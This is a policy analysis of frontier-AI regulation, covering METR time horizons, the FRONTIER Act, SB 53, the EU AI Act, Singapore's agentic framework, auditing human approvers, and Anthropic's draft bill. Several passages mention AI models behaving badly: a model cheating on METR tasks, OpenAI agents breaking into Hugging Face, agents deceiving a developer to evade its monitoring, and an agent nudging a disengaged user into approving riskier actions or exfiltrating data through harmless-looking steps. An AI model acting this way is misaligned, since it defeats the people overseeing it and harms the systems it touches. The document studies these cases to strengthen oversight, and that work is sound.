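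The uncertainty has grown as models have improved. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it measured a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, 2026). METR considered its tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so the higher figure mainly shows that the model had exceeded the range the test could measure. A developer near a legal threshold would prefer the lower figure, but a model is hardly safer because it gets results by breaking the rules. A law that used time horizons should therefore require developers to report both figures.

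METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities used in AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models lagged on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

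Outside analysts trust the trend more than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, and the gap between the two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol equals at least 18 months.

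Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a legislature set its line at "ten times today's horizon", AI systems could take years to reach it or very little time.

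The figures are also a poor guide to work outside software. METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on those tasks. Success half the time is also an odd standard for a system that might cause a disaster, because an attacker who can retry needs a far lower success rate and a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs a far higher one. METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length to measure 99% reliability.

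Regulators can still use time horizons to track how fast frontier models are improving, and a sharp rise is a good reason to test a new model more thoroughly. But time horizons are too imprecise to be the only basis for deciding whether a company has legal duties. Like any capability test, they also require a finished model, and METR says each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

### How current rules use autonomy

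#### The American bill

The FRONTIER Act uses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, one branch of which covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". Its tiers, however, depend on compute and money, so a developer cannot leave them by adding a human approval step.

An approval button could still affect whether a danger counts under the U.S. House of Representatives bill. Suppose a customer's employee approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day without reading them, and one of them starts a cyberattack. The bill's word "meaningful" suggests that this oversight should not count, but the bill doesn't define it. A developer could argue that the model acted under oversight because a person approved the action. The bill would be clearer if it said that approval counts only when the person understood the action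 and had a real chance to refuse it.

The bill's definition of "substantial modification" could also cover increases in autonomy. The term means a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as adding a new feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Commerce Department officials would have 180 days after enactment to write the criteria. They could specify that letting a model run code or spend money without approval counts as a substantial modification.

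Even then, a gap would remain, because the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer that gave its internal agents more freedom would arguably not have changed how it deployed the model. The July break-in began with agents in that position, so the criteria, or preferably the bill, should mention internal use.

#### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version of its guidance specifically for AI agents in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The guidance applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them.

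IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things it has permission to do. It treats autonomy as something that makes errors likelier, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable than one following a fixed procedure. How bad an error would be depends on other factors:

- how much error the task can tolerate
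- whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems
- whether it can change data or only read it
- whether anyone can undo what it does

The framework is a better way to assess a deployment than a single autonomy score. An agent that schedules internal meetings on its own is less concerning than one that drafts payments for a clerk to approve, because a mistaken meeting is easy to cancel. The framework also gives four levels of human involvement, citing Feng and colleagues, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes.

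IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments, and when an agent behaves unusually. It accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent in a large organisation, so it also recommends automatic alerts.

The Singaporean guidance is for deployers and has no separate tier for the most capable models. A company that followed every recommendation would still not know whether the model inside its agent could help someone make a biological weapon. The guidance suits the insurer in the earlier example, and a legislature could adopt much of it without changing the rules for frontier developers.

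IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says the new version includes case studies from organisations that have applied the framework. More than 60 companies sent feedback, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), and the revision adds guidance on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much.

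### Approval in name only

If a law sets lighter duties for systems with a human approver, the cheapest way for a company to qualify is to hire someone to click "approve". An employee who handles 1,000 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. Even if the company doesn't intend to evade the law, staff who have approved hundreds of harmless requests will stop reading them closely.

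Experiments in medicine show that automated advice can strongly sway trained people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

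*Automation bias* (2012), a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, found a smaller effect. It pooled studies of software that advises doctors and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. None of these studies involved people approving an AI agent's actions, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But they make it unsafe to assume that an expert reviewer will catch most errors, and an office worker with a queue of requests has less training and probably less time.

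An agent can also make careful approval difficult. It might ask to read a file, then to compress it, then to upload it to another server. Each request looks routine, and the user can tell that data is leaving the company only by considering them together. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually get a disengaged user to approve riskier actions.

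#### Checking that approval is real

The approval rate alone is weak evidence that a reviewer is checking an agent's requests. If 1% of the requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. An auditor would have trouble distinguishing the two reviewers by their totals.

Planted errors are a much better test. The deployer, or preferably an outside auditor, slips harmful requests into the queue, blocks them from taking effect and counts how many the reviewer stops. The number of planted requests matters. If a reviewer misses none of n, the highest miss rate m still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

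(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Reviewers who catch all 20 planted requests could still miss almost 14% of real ones. Lowering that figure to 1% requires catching all of about 300. The planted requests should include harmful sequences of harmless-looking steps and look like the agent's ordinary requests, or reviewers will learn to spot the test.

Short, clear requests, which IMDA recommends, help reviewers decide quickly, but a short summary written by the agent can leave out the part that matters. The reviewer should therefore be able to see the whole plan and the exact action. The system also has to wait for an answer. If it goes ahead when nobody replies within a minute, a busy reviewer can approve an action by doing nothing. Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being penalized for slowing the work down, which an auditor can check by looking at what happened after past refusals.

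Some actions happen too fast for a person to review, as Knight's trades did. For those, the deployer should set limits that the agent cannot change, such as a maximum amount of money or a fixed list of systems it may contact, and have a person approve them. If a deployer can show neither working limits nor reviewers who catch planted errors, a regulator should treat the product as fully autonomous, even if it has an approval screen.

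## Combining the tests and attaching duties

Legislators usually combine several tests because one test may catch a system that another misses. A training-compute test misses an efficient model, a revenue test misses a rich laboratory without customers, and a capability test comes too late to protect a model during training. How legislators combine the tests determines which mistakes will be most common.

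### Three ways to join tests

An all-of rule covers only systems that meet every condition, while an any-of rule covers systems that meet at least one. A sequential rule applies a quick test to every system and a closer test only to those the quick test flags.

Suppose developers release 1,025 general-purpose models in a year, of which 25 are dangerous and 1,000 are harmless. A compute test and a company-size test each catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, and the two tests err independently. The all-of rule catches a dangerous model only if both tests flag it, so it catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them, or 16 of the 25. The any-of rule misses a dangerous model only if both tests miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 of them, or 24.

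To use the tests in sequence, the legislature sets a lower compute threshold that covers 24 of the dangerous models and 200 harmless ones. Testers then examine all 224 for dangerous capabilities, missing one dangerous model in eight and wrongly flagging one harmless model in twenty.

| Rule (invented figures) | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models needlessly caught |
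|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| All-of | 16 | 9 | 10 |
| Any-of | 24 | 1 | 190 |
| Sequence | 21 | 4 | 10 |

The sequence is also an all-of rule, since duties apply only to a model that both tests pick out. It does better here because the capability test is more accurate than the company-size test, and because the compute line can be set low enough to catch many harmless models. The developer of a harmless model above that line faces one round of testing instead of years of duties. If a round costs $1 million, testing 224 models costs $224 million, against just over $1 billion for testing all of them. However, the compute screen lets one dangerous model through untested.

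The table overstates the benefit of the any-of rule, because real tests tend to make the same mistakes. If the compute test and the company-size test miss the same five dangerous models, the any-of rule catches 20 dangerous models, and the second test adds only harmless ones. Compute and AI spending probably overlap a lot, since developers spend much of their money on chips. Both tests would miss a narrow biological model from a university laboratory, however a statute combined them. A drafter gains more from pairing tests that fail for different reasons, such as a compute test and a capability test.

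The choice also affects how easily a developer can evade the rule. A developer can escape an all-of rule by getting below any one threshold, so adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold gives it another way out. To escape an any-of rule, it has to get below every threshold.

The amount of needless coverage that is tolerable depends on the cost of the duties. Moving from the all-of rule to the any-of rule brings in 188 more models, 8 of them dangerous. If the duties cost $5 million a year for each model, the extra coverage costs $940 million a year, or about $118 million for each extra dangerous model caught. If, as assumed earlier, the duties halve the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, this is worthwhile only if each of those dangerous models has more than about a 1 in 425 chance of causing one each year. If the duties cost a tenth as much, the threshold falls to about 1 in 4,250.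 This supports having several tiers, with broad triggers for cheap duties and narrow triggers for expensive ones.

#### How the current laws do it

A model enters the EU AI Act's upper tier if it passes the compute threshold or the Commission designates it. A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act use compute alone for their lowest tier. Their higher tiers add financial conditions and require every condition to be met, including compute.

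In both American texts, capability tests appear only among the duties. A large developer must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess its frontier models against them and decide what to do about the results. The results can change a model's safeguards, but they can't bring a company into the second tier. If a small laboratory's own tests showed that its model could coach someone through making a pathogen, the laboratory would still be outside that tier because its revenue is too low. A better second tier would cover developers that spend heavily on AI and any developer above the compute line whose tests fail to rule out danger.

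### The duties, from light to heavy

| Duty | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish facts about the model | Every provider, but only a summary of the training content | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Report serious incidents | Upper tier, "without undue delay" | Every frontier developer, within 15 days | Every frontier developer, within 72 hours |
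| Assess and manage risk | Upper tier | Large developers, under a published framework of their own | Large developers, under a published framework that meets federal minimums |
| Secure the parameters | Upper tier | Large developers, through the framework | Large developers, through the framework |
| Outside audit | No regular audit, though the Commission can evaluate a model itself | None | Large developers, every year |
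| Independent verification | None | None | Very large developers, at least every six months |
| Power to suspend | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce, over any frontier developer |

The duties in the federal bill are cumulative, so a very large developer owes everything in its column.

#### Publication and incident reports

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. The report covers the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework. The smallest frontier developers don't need a framework, so their reports could contain no risk results. A developer can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why and sends the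 full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the scheme.

The American texts differ more on incidents than the table shows. In California, theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The federal bill does not have that condition. It also gives a developer 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

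OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July but hurt nobody. Because nobody was hurt, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report under SB 53, unless the agents had deceived it to get round its monitoring, which is a separate ground for reporting. The federal wording covers any "loss of control" but doesn't define the phrase. Drafters should follow the federal version and add a definition, so that regulators can learn from incidents that hurt nobody before a similar one causes harm.

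#### Frameworks and security

A framework is a company's written account of how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow one, but leaves the content mostly to them. The federal bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements, and calls for a yearly review of them. The bill also requires large developers to summarize for the government, normally every three months, the risks from using their models internally. California has a similar rule.

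A developer that significantly changes its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. That is too late to be much use, because the developer could already have judged a model against the new wording. Anthropic reworded its higher biological threshold in May 2026 and judged Claude Mythos 5 against the new wording about two weeks later. Under this clause, it could have waited about two more weeks to explain the change. Requiring developers to publish their reasons before they apply new wording to any model would fix this.

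Both American texts address the security of a model's parameters only in the framework, so only large developers have a duty to protect them. A laboratory in the lowest federal tier would have to report a theft within 72 hours, but the bill would not require it to prevent one. The security duty should apply one tier lower, where compute is the only trigger, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever its developer earns.

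#### Audits

The federal bill requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

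The auditor mainly checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass if the framework meets the federal minimums. The first audit may also find very little. A company that grows into the tier has 90 days to publish a framework and the same 90 days to hire an auditor, who might be checking compliance with a week-old framework. A drafter could leave a few months between the two deadlines.

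#### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

After the IVO delivers a report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion of that plan. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report it within seven days. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The government receives each report when the developer does, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording first.

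The standard the IVO applies is less convincing. Under the bill, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that expected $200 billion in benefits could accept a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $100 billion. The people who would die might not be the customers who benefit. The bill would leave private firms to decide, case by case, how much danger the public should accept. A legislature could instead set a ceiling on the risk, or at least direct the Under Secretary to set one.

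Independence is another problem. IVOs must be independent of the AI industry, but their only compulsory customers would be the few companies that pass the bill's highest spending and revenue thresholds. A verifier with so few clients would have a strong financial reason to keep each one. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary and requires a yearly study of whether the market is working. Letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers and collect their fees would address the conflict more directly.

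An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Its main risk would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a good incentive to look hard for problems, though it may also encourage them to make very long lists of recommendations.

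The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. Even if the first licence were issued on the same day as the rules, a company could wait about 18 months after enactment before hiring one.

#### The power to suspend

The heaviest power in the bill belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It works in three stages:

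1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

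No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks on one official's preliminary judgement. This power is serious but brief, and a court that took six months to rule could do little about a model that was already attacking power stations. Breaking an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and up to ten years in prison if the breach was wilful.

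An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone already running a downloaded open-weight model independently could continue to do so.

The European power is narrower than the American one in that the Commission can take a model off the EU market but has no comparable power to halt its training or internal use elsewhere. But it covers more models, because the American power applies only above 10^26 operations. The Secretary could not use it against a smaller model, even one that had just helped somebody release a pathogen. An emergency power needs no compute threshold, because anyone using it would already have direct evidence of danger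 and would not need compute as a proxy.

### The bill's progress and its rival

No AI bill that cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

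On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a competitor to the FRONTIER Act. It would also require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with fines and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further. The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to a statement from Beyer carried by Targeted News Service.

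The two proposals therefore differ most in how they treat state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties for catastrophic risk on any company that trains an AI model, but the bill's own duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Congress could thus place no such duties on a small developer and also stop California from imposing them. A state might reply that the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as coming only from frontier models, so the ban doesn't apply to a law about smaller ones, but a court would have to decide whether that is correct.

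Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the ban on state laws in the sponsors' June draft would have expired after three years. The July bill has no expiry date. A drafter who wants a single national rule but doubts that Congress has found the right tiers should restore the time limit.

### Six systems under three regimes

The next table shows how the three regimes would apply to six invented systems, as if the FRONTIER Act were in force. The first five systems are in use or on offer in both Europe and the United States. The large firm in the fourth and sixth rows has earned $20 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years, and the laboratory has earned $20 million and spent $2 billion. In this table, a system is in the top tier if its abilities are near those of today's most advanced models.

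| System | Belongs in the top tier? | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice router | No | Outside: correct | Outside: correct | Outside: correct |
| CV screener | No | Outside the model tiers: correct | Outside: correct | Outside: correct |
| Open-weight model near the frontier, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Lower tier: missed, unless the Commission designates it | Outside: missed | Outside: missed |
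| Large firm's model, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Disputed | Upper tier: perhaps needlessly caught | Outside: perhaps missed | Outside: perhaps missed |
| Model from a laboratory with almost no revenue, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Upper tier: correct | Lower tier: partly missed | Lowest tier: partly missed |
| Large firm's internal model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Probably outside: missed | Upper tier: correct | Highest tier: correct |

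None of the three regimes imposes frontier safety duties on ordinary automation. In Europe, duties do apply to the CV screener, but they rightly come from a separate part of the AI Act, which lists hiring as a high-risk use. The regimes do worse on the dangerous systems. Three systems clearly belong in the top tier, but none of them qualifies for it under every law, and one doesn't qualify under any.

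#### The open-weight model

This model resembles DeepSeek-V3. Leaving it out of the law matters only if frontier models are dangerous, because if the best models can't help anyone make a weapon, one that is nearly as good can't either. That argument for leaving it out has weakened. Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to give significant help with known biological or chemical weapons, so omitting an open-weight model close behind them could be a serious mistake.

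The Commission can designate such a model, so the European rules are less certain to miss it than the American ones. But designation would probably come after release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Before designation, its provider would have very few duties, because the AI Act exempts most open-source models below the upper tier from its documentation requirements.

#### The large firm's released model

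Whether a model trained on 4 × 10^25 FLOP needs heavy duties depends on when it was trained. Llama 3.1 405B used about that much in 2024 and is now far behind the frontier. If training has become three times as efficient each year, a developer using the same compute two years later could build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, well above the American line. In that case, the European cell is correct for the newer model and the American cells are misses. For Llama, the American cells are correct and the European cell is wrong, and its provider would have a good case for leaving the upper tier.

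Under the American laws, even if the firm were already a large frontier developer because of another model, its framework would only have to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators could change that with one sentence requiring a covered company to assess every general-purpose model it releases, whatever the compute. The company would already have the staff and tests to do this.

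#### The laboratory and the internal model

In the American columns, the laboratory has to publish basic facts and report incidents, and the federal bill would let the Secretary suspend its model. But the laboratory would not need a framework, an audit or a security plan. It could afford all three, so "partly missed" is a fair description.

The EU's AI Act covers the laboratory because it has no test of company size, but it probably doesn't cover the internal model because its duties depend on a model being placed on the market. It might cover the model if the firm used it to run a service sold to Europeans. The American laws cover the model from training onward, although the firm need not publish a report on it while it stays inside the company.

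If the laboratory, too, had kept its model to itself, it would probably have dropped from the upper tier in Europe to no tier, and its American tiers would not have changed. A drafter can avoid both kinds of gap by starting from training, as the American rules do, and leaving out the revenue condition, as the European rules do.

### Do fixed costs favour large firms?

A safety team costs much the same whether a developer has fifty customers or fifty million. Critics therefore argue that heavy duties protect the companies best able to pay, and good evidence from other fields supports them. Congress tightened the rules on company audits in 2002. A 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. Congress later excused smaller companies from one of the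 most expensive parts of the rules.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act rely on tiers to avoid the same result. In the press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups free to build new technology. There is no estimate of compliance costs in that release or in the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, so the claim is hard to check exactly. Some invented costs give a sense of scale:

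| Federal tier | Smallest budget that fits the tier | Assumed yearly cost of the duties | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $70 million, for one training run of 10^26 operations | $500,000 | 0.7% |
| Middle | $333 million a year on AI | $5 million | 1.5% |
| Highest | $3.3 billion a year on AI | $50 million | 1.5% |

The duties would have to cost several times these amounts to determine who could compete at the frontier. Chips are a much higher barrier. Light duties in the lower tiers therefore mostly answer the objection, and if anything the federal bill's lowest tier is too light.

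The reply is weaker on penalties. Under the bill, a frontier developer of any size could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation of the reporting rules. The laboratory in the table earns less than $7 million a year, so one week at the maximum would exceed its annual revenue. The largest companies would hardly notice the same fine. SB 53 has the opposite flaw, because its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and smaller ones face no stated fine for breaching their duties. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million. A maximum fine set as a share of AI spending would deter big companies without ruining small ones. A share of revenue would not work, because the laboratory's fine would be almost nothing.

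Fixed costs are also hard on companies that grow suddenly. A company has 90 days from entering the federal middle tier to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. A company entering for the first time has to recruit people for this work, most of which an established developer has already done. Allowing six months for everything except security and incident reporting would be fairer and add little risk.

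### The complaint that SB 53 checks too little

Other critics think the lighter laws require too little. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders that openness about frontier AI would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and audits to be mandatory and independent. The letter was about federal legislation, but its argument also applies to SB 53, under which a company writes its own safety rules and no outsider regularly checks whether it follows them.

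*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing particular safeguards into a statute, but a much weaker one against audits, because an auditor checks a company against the company's current rules, which can change every month.

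SB 53 does have some checks. It protects employees who report dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. The July federal bill does not protect whistleblowers, although it would let anyone report an incident confidentially. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the means to verify what the companies say. They also conclude that the state needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

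Verification is currently the weaker half. An official can read a company's published framework to see what it promised, but usually needs an insider to find out whether it kept the promise. METR's reviewers, for instance, came to doubt Anthropic's monitoring because of nonpublic material.

A compliance audit is the cheapest remedy, and California could get one without waiting for the FRONTIER Act or building a licensing system. Illinois uses the same two thresholds and already requires an independent audit, so most companies in California's upper tier will have to commission one anyway. California could require those companies to submit a copy of the audit.

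## Setting the numbers and revising them

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this threshold was far below the frontier and would burden start-ups. Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak.

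### What Anthropic proposed

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page discussion draft, last edited on 29 September. The draft never mentions Anthropic, but the company confirmed that it was circulating the text, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). The draft is unfinished, with an empty findings section and a choice of titles, one of them the AEGIS Act.

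The draft sets a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It also has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test. The Department of Commerce would be the regulator, outside evaluators would grade the models every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

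The draft grew out of a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework covers a developer only if it builds models that take more than 10^25 FLOP and either has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The laboratory described in earlier sections has no customers, but the framework would still cover it in any year when it spent that much. The FRONTIER Act requires both financial conditions, so it would leave the laboratory in the lowest tier.

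### Measuring from the frontier or from the danger

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports David Sacks's argument that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September was about half that size, but developers keep many of their figures secret, so Sacks may be right. Either way, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP uses far less compute than the largest models.

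Sacks also warns about who would have to pay. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he accepts that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warns that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Falling computing prices could widen its reach in this way. At the prices given earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million to $13 million. If that price halves every two years, the same run will cost roughly $2 million to $3 million in four years, which many start-ups could afford.

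The revenue test resolves much of this, at least if it separates the draft's two tiers as California's test does. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would then have only the lighter duties, and under Anthropic's June framework it would have none.

Sacks's objection is stronger for large companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a software company with $2 billion in revenue fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B to answer customers' questions. The draft counts Meta's original training run, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the software company has arguably trained a frontier model even if its own share was a thousandth of the total. The FRONTIER Act has a similar ambiguity, but far fewer open-weight models exceed its higher threshold. A clause like the EU's one-third rule would remove the problem, as would counting only a company's revenue from AI, if its AI business is small.

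Anthropic's framework is meant to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, however far they are behind the leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train such models may fall. It bases the 10^25 figure on its "current understanding" of what dangerous models require, but the framework gives no test results to support it.

Published estimates allow a rough check. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had reached its lower weapons threshold. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that the model took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or possibly as little as 5 × 10^25. If training has become three times as efficient each year since the model's release, a developer could build a similar model in December 2026 with 0.9 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency has doubled each year instead, the range is 1.7 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

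These numbers are uncertain, and "could not rule out" is weaker than a finding of danger. Still, every figure in both ranges is below 10^26, and nearly all are above 10^25. On this evidence, Anthropic's threshold is about right for a first screen, though with little margin, and the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act is probably already too high for this danger. Sacks is right that few models just above 10^25 FLOP are at the frontier, but the law is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and a model can contribute to one without being at the frontier.

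A lower compute line covers more harmless models, so the duties triggered by compute alone should be light. Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing the training compute of the smallest model it has placed above its lower weapons threshold.

### The complaint that the draft is too weak

Sacks objects to how many developers the draft covers, while safety advocates object to how little it would do about them. These objections are compatible. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the advocates’ main complaints.

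The outside evaluators could certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluators would still have the same conflict of interest as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, who also depend on keeping their clients. In its own June framework, Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

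Stopping a model would also be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The court would decide without deferring to the department or to the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order could do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

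Anthropic's best defence is that the power to halt a company's main product is open to abuse. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, makes this argument in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says courts should apply a meaningful standard that still lets them act quickly in an emergency. Mowshowitz replies that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

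The FRONTIER Act lets a single official issue a 45-day order, which gives the company too little protection. The Anthropic draft requires the government to provide too much proof at a stage when it may have little. A drafter can address both problems by letting a judge grant a suspension of a few days on preliminary evidence, then requiring a full hearing with a higher standard of proof. The judge should weigh the harm on both sides.

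The draft might leave the government with less power than it has now. It would prevent states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and Stanciuc reports that it also bars every federal agency and official except Commerce from doing so. Cimino says the proposal does not replace the government's other national security powers. If Anthropic intends that, the bill should list the powers it preserves.

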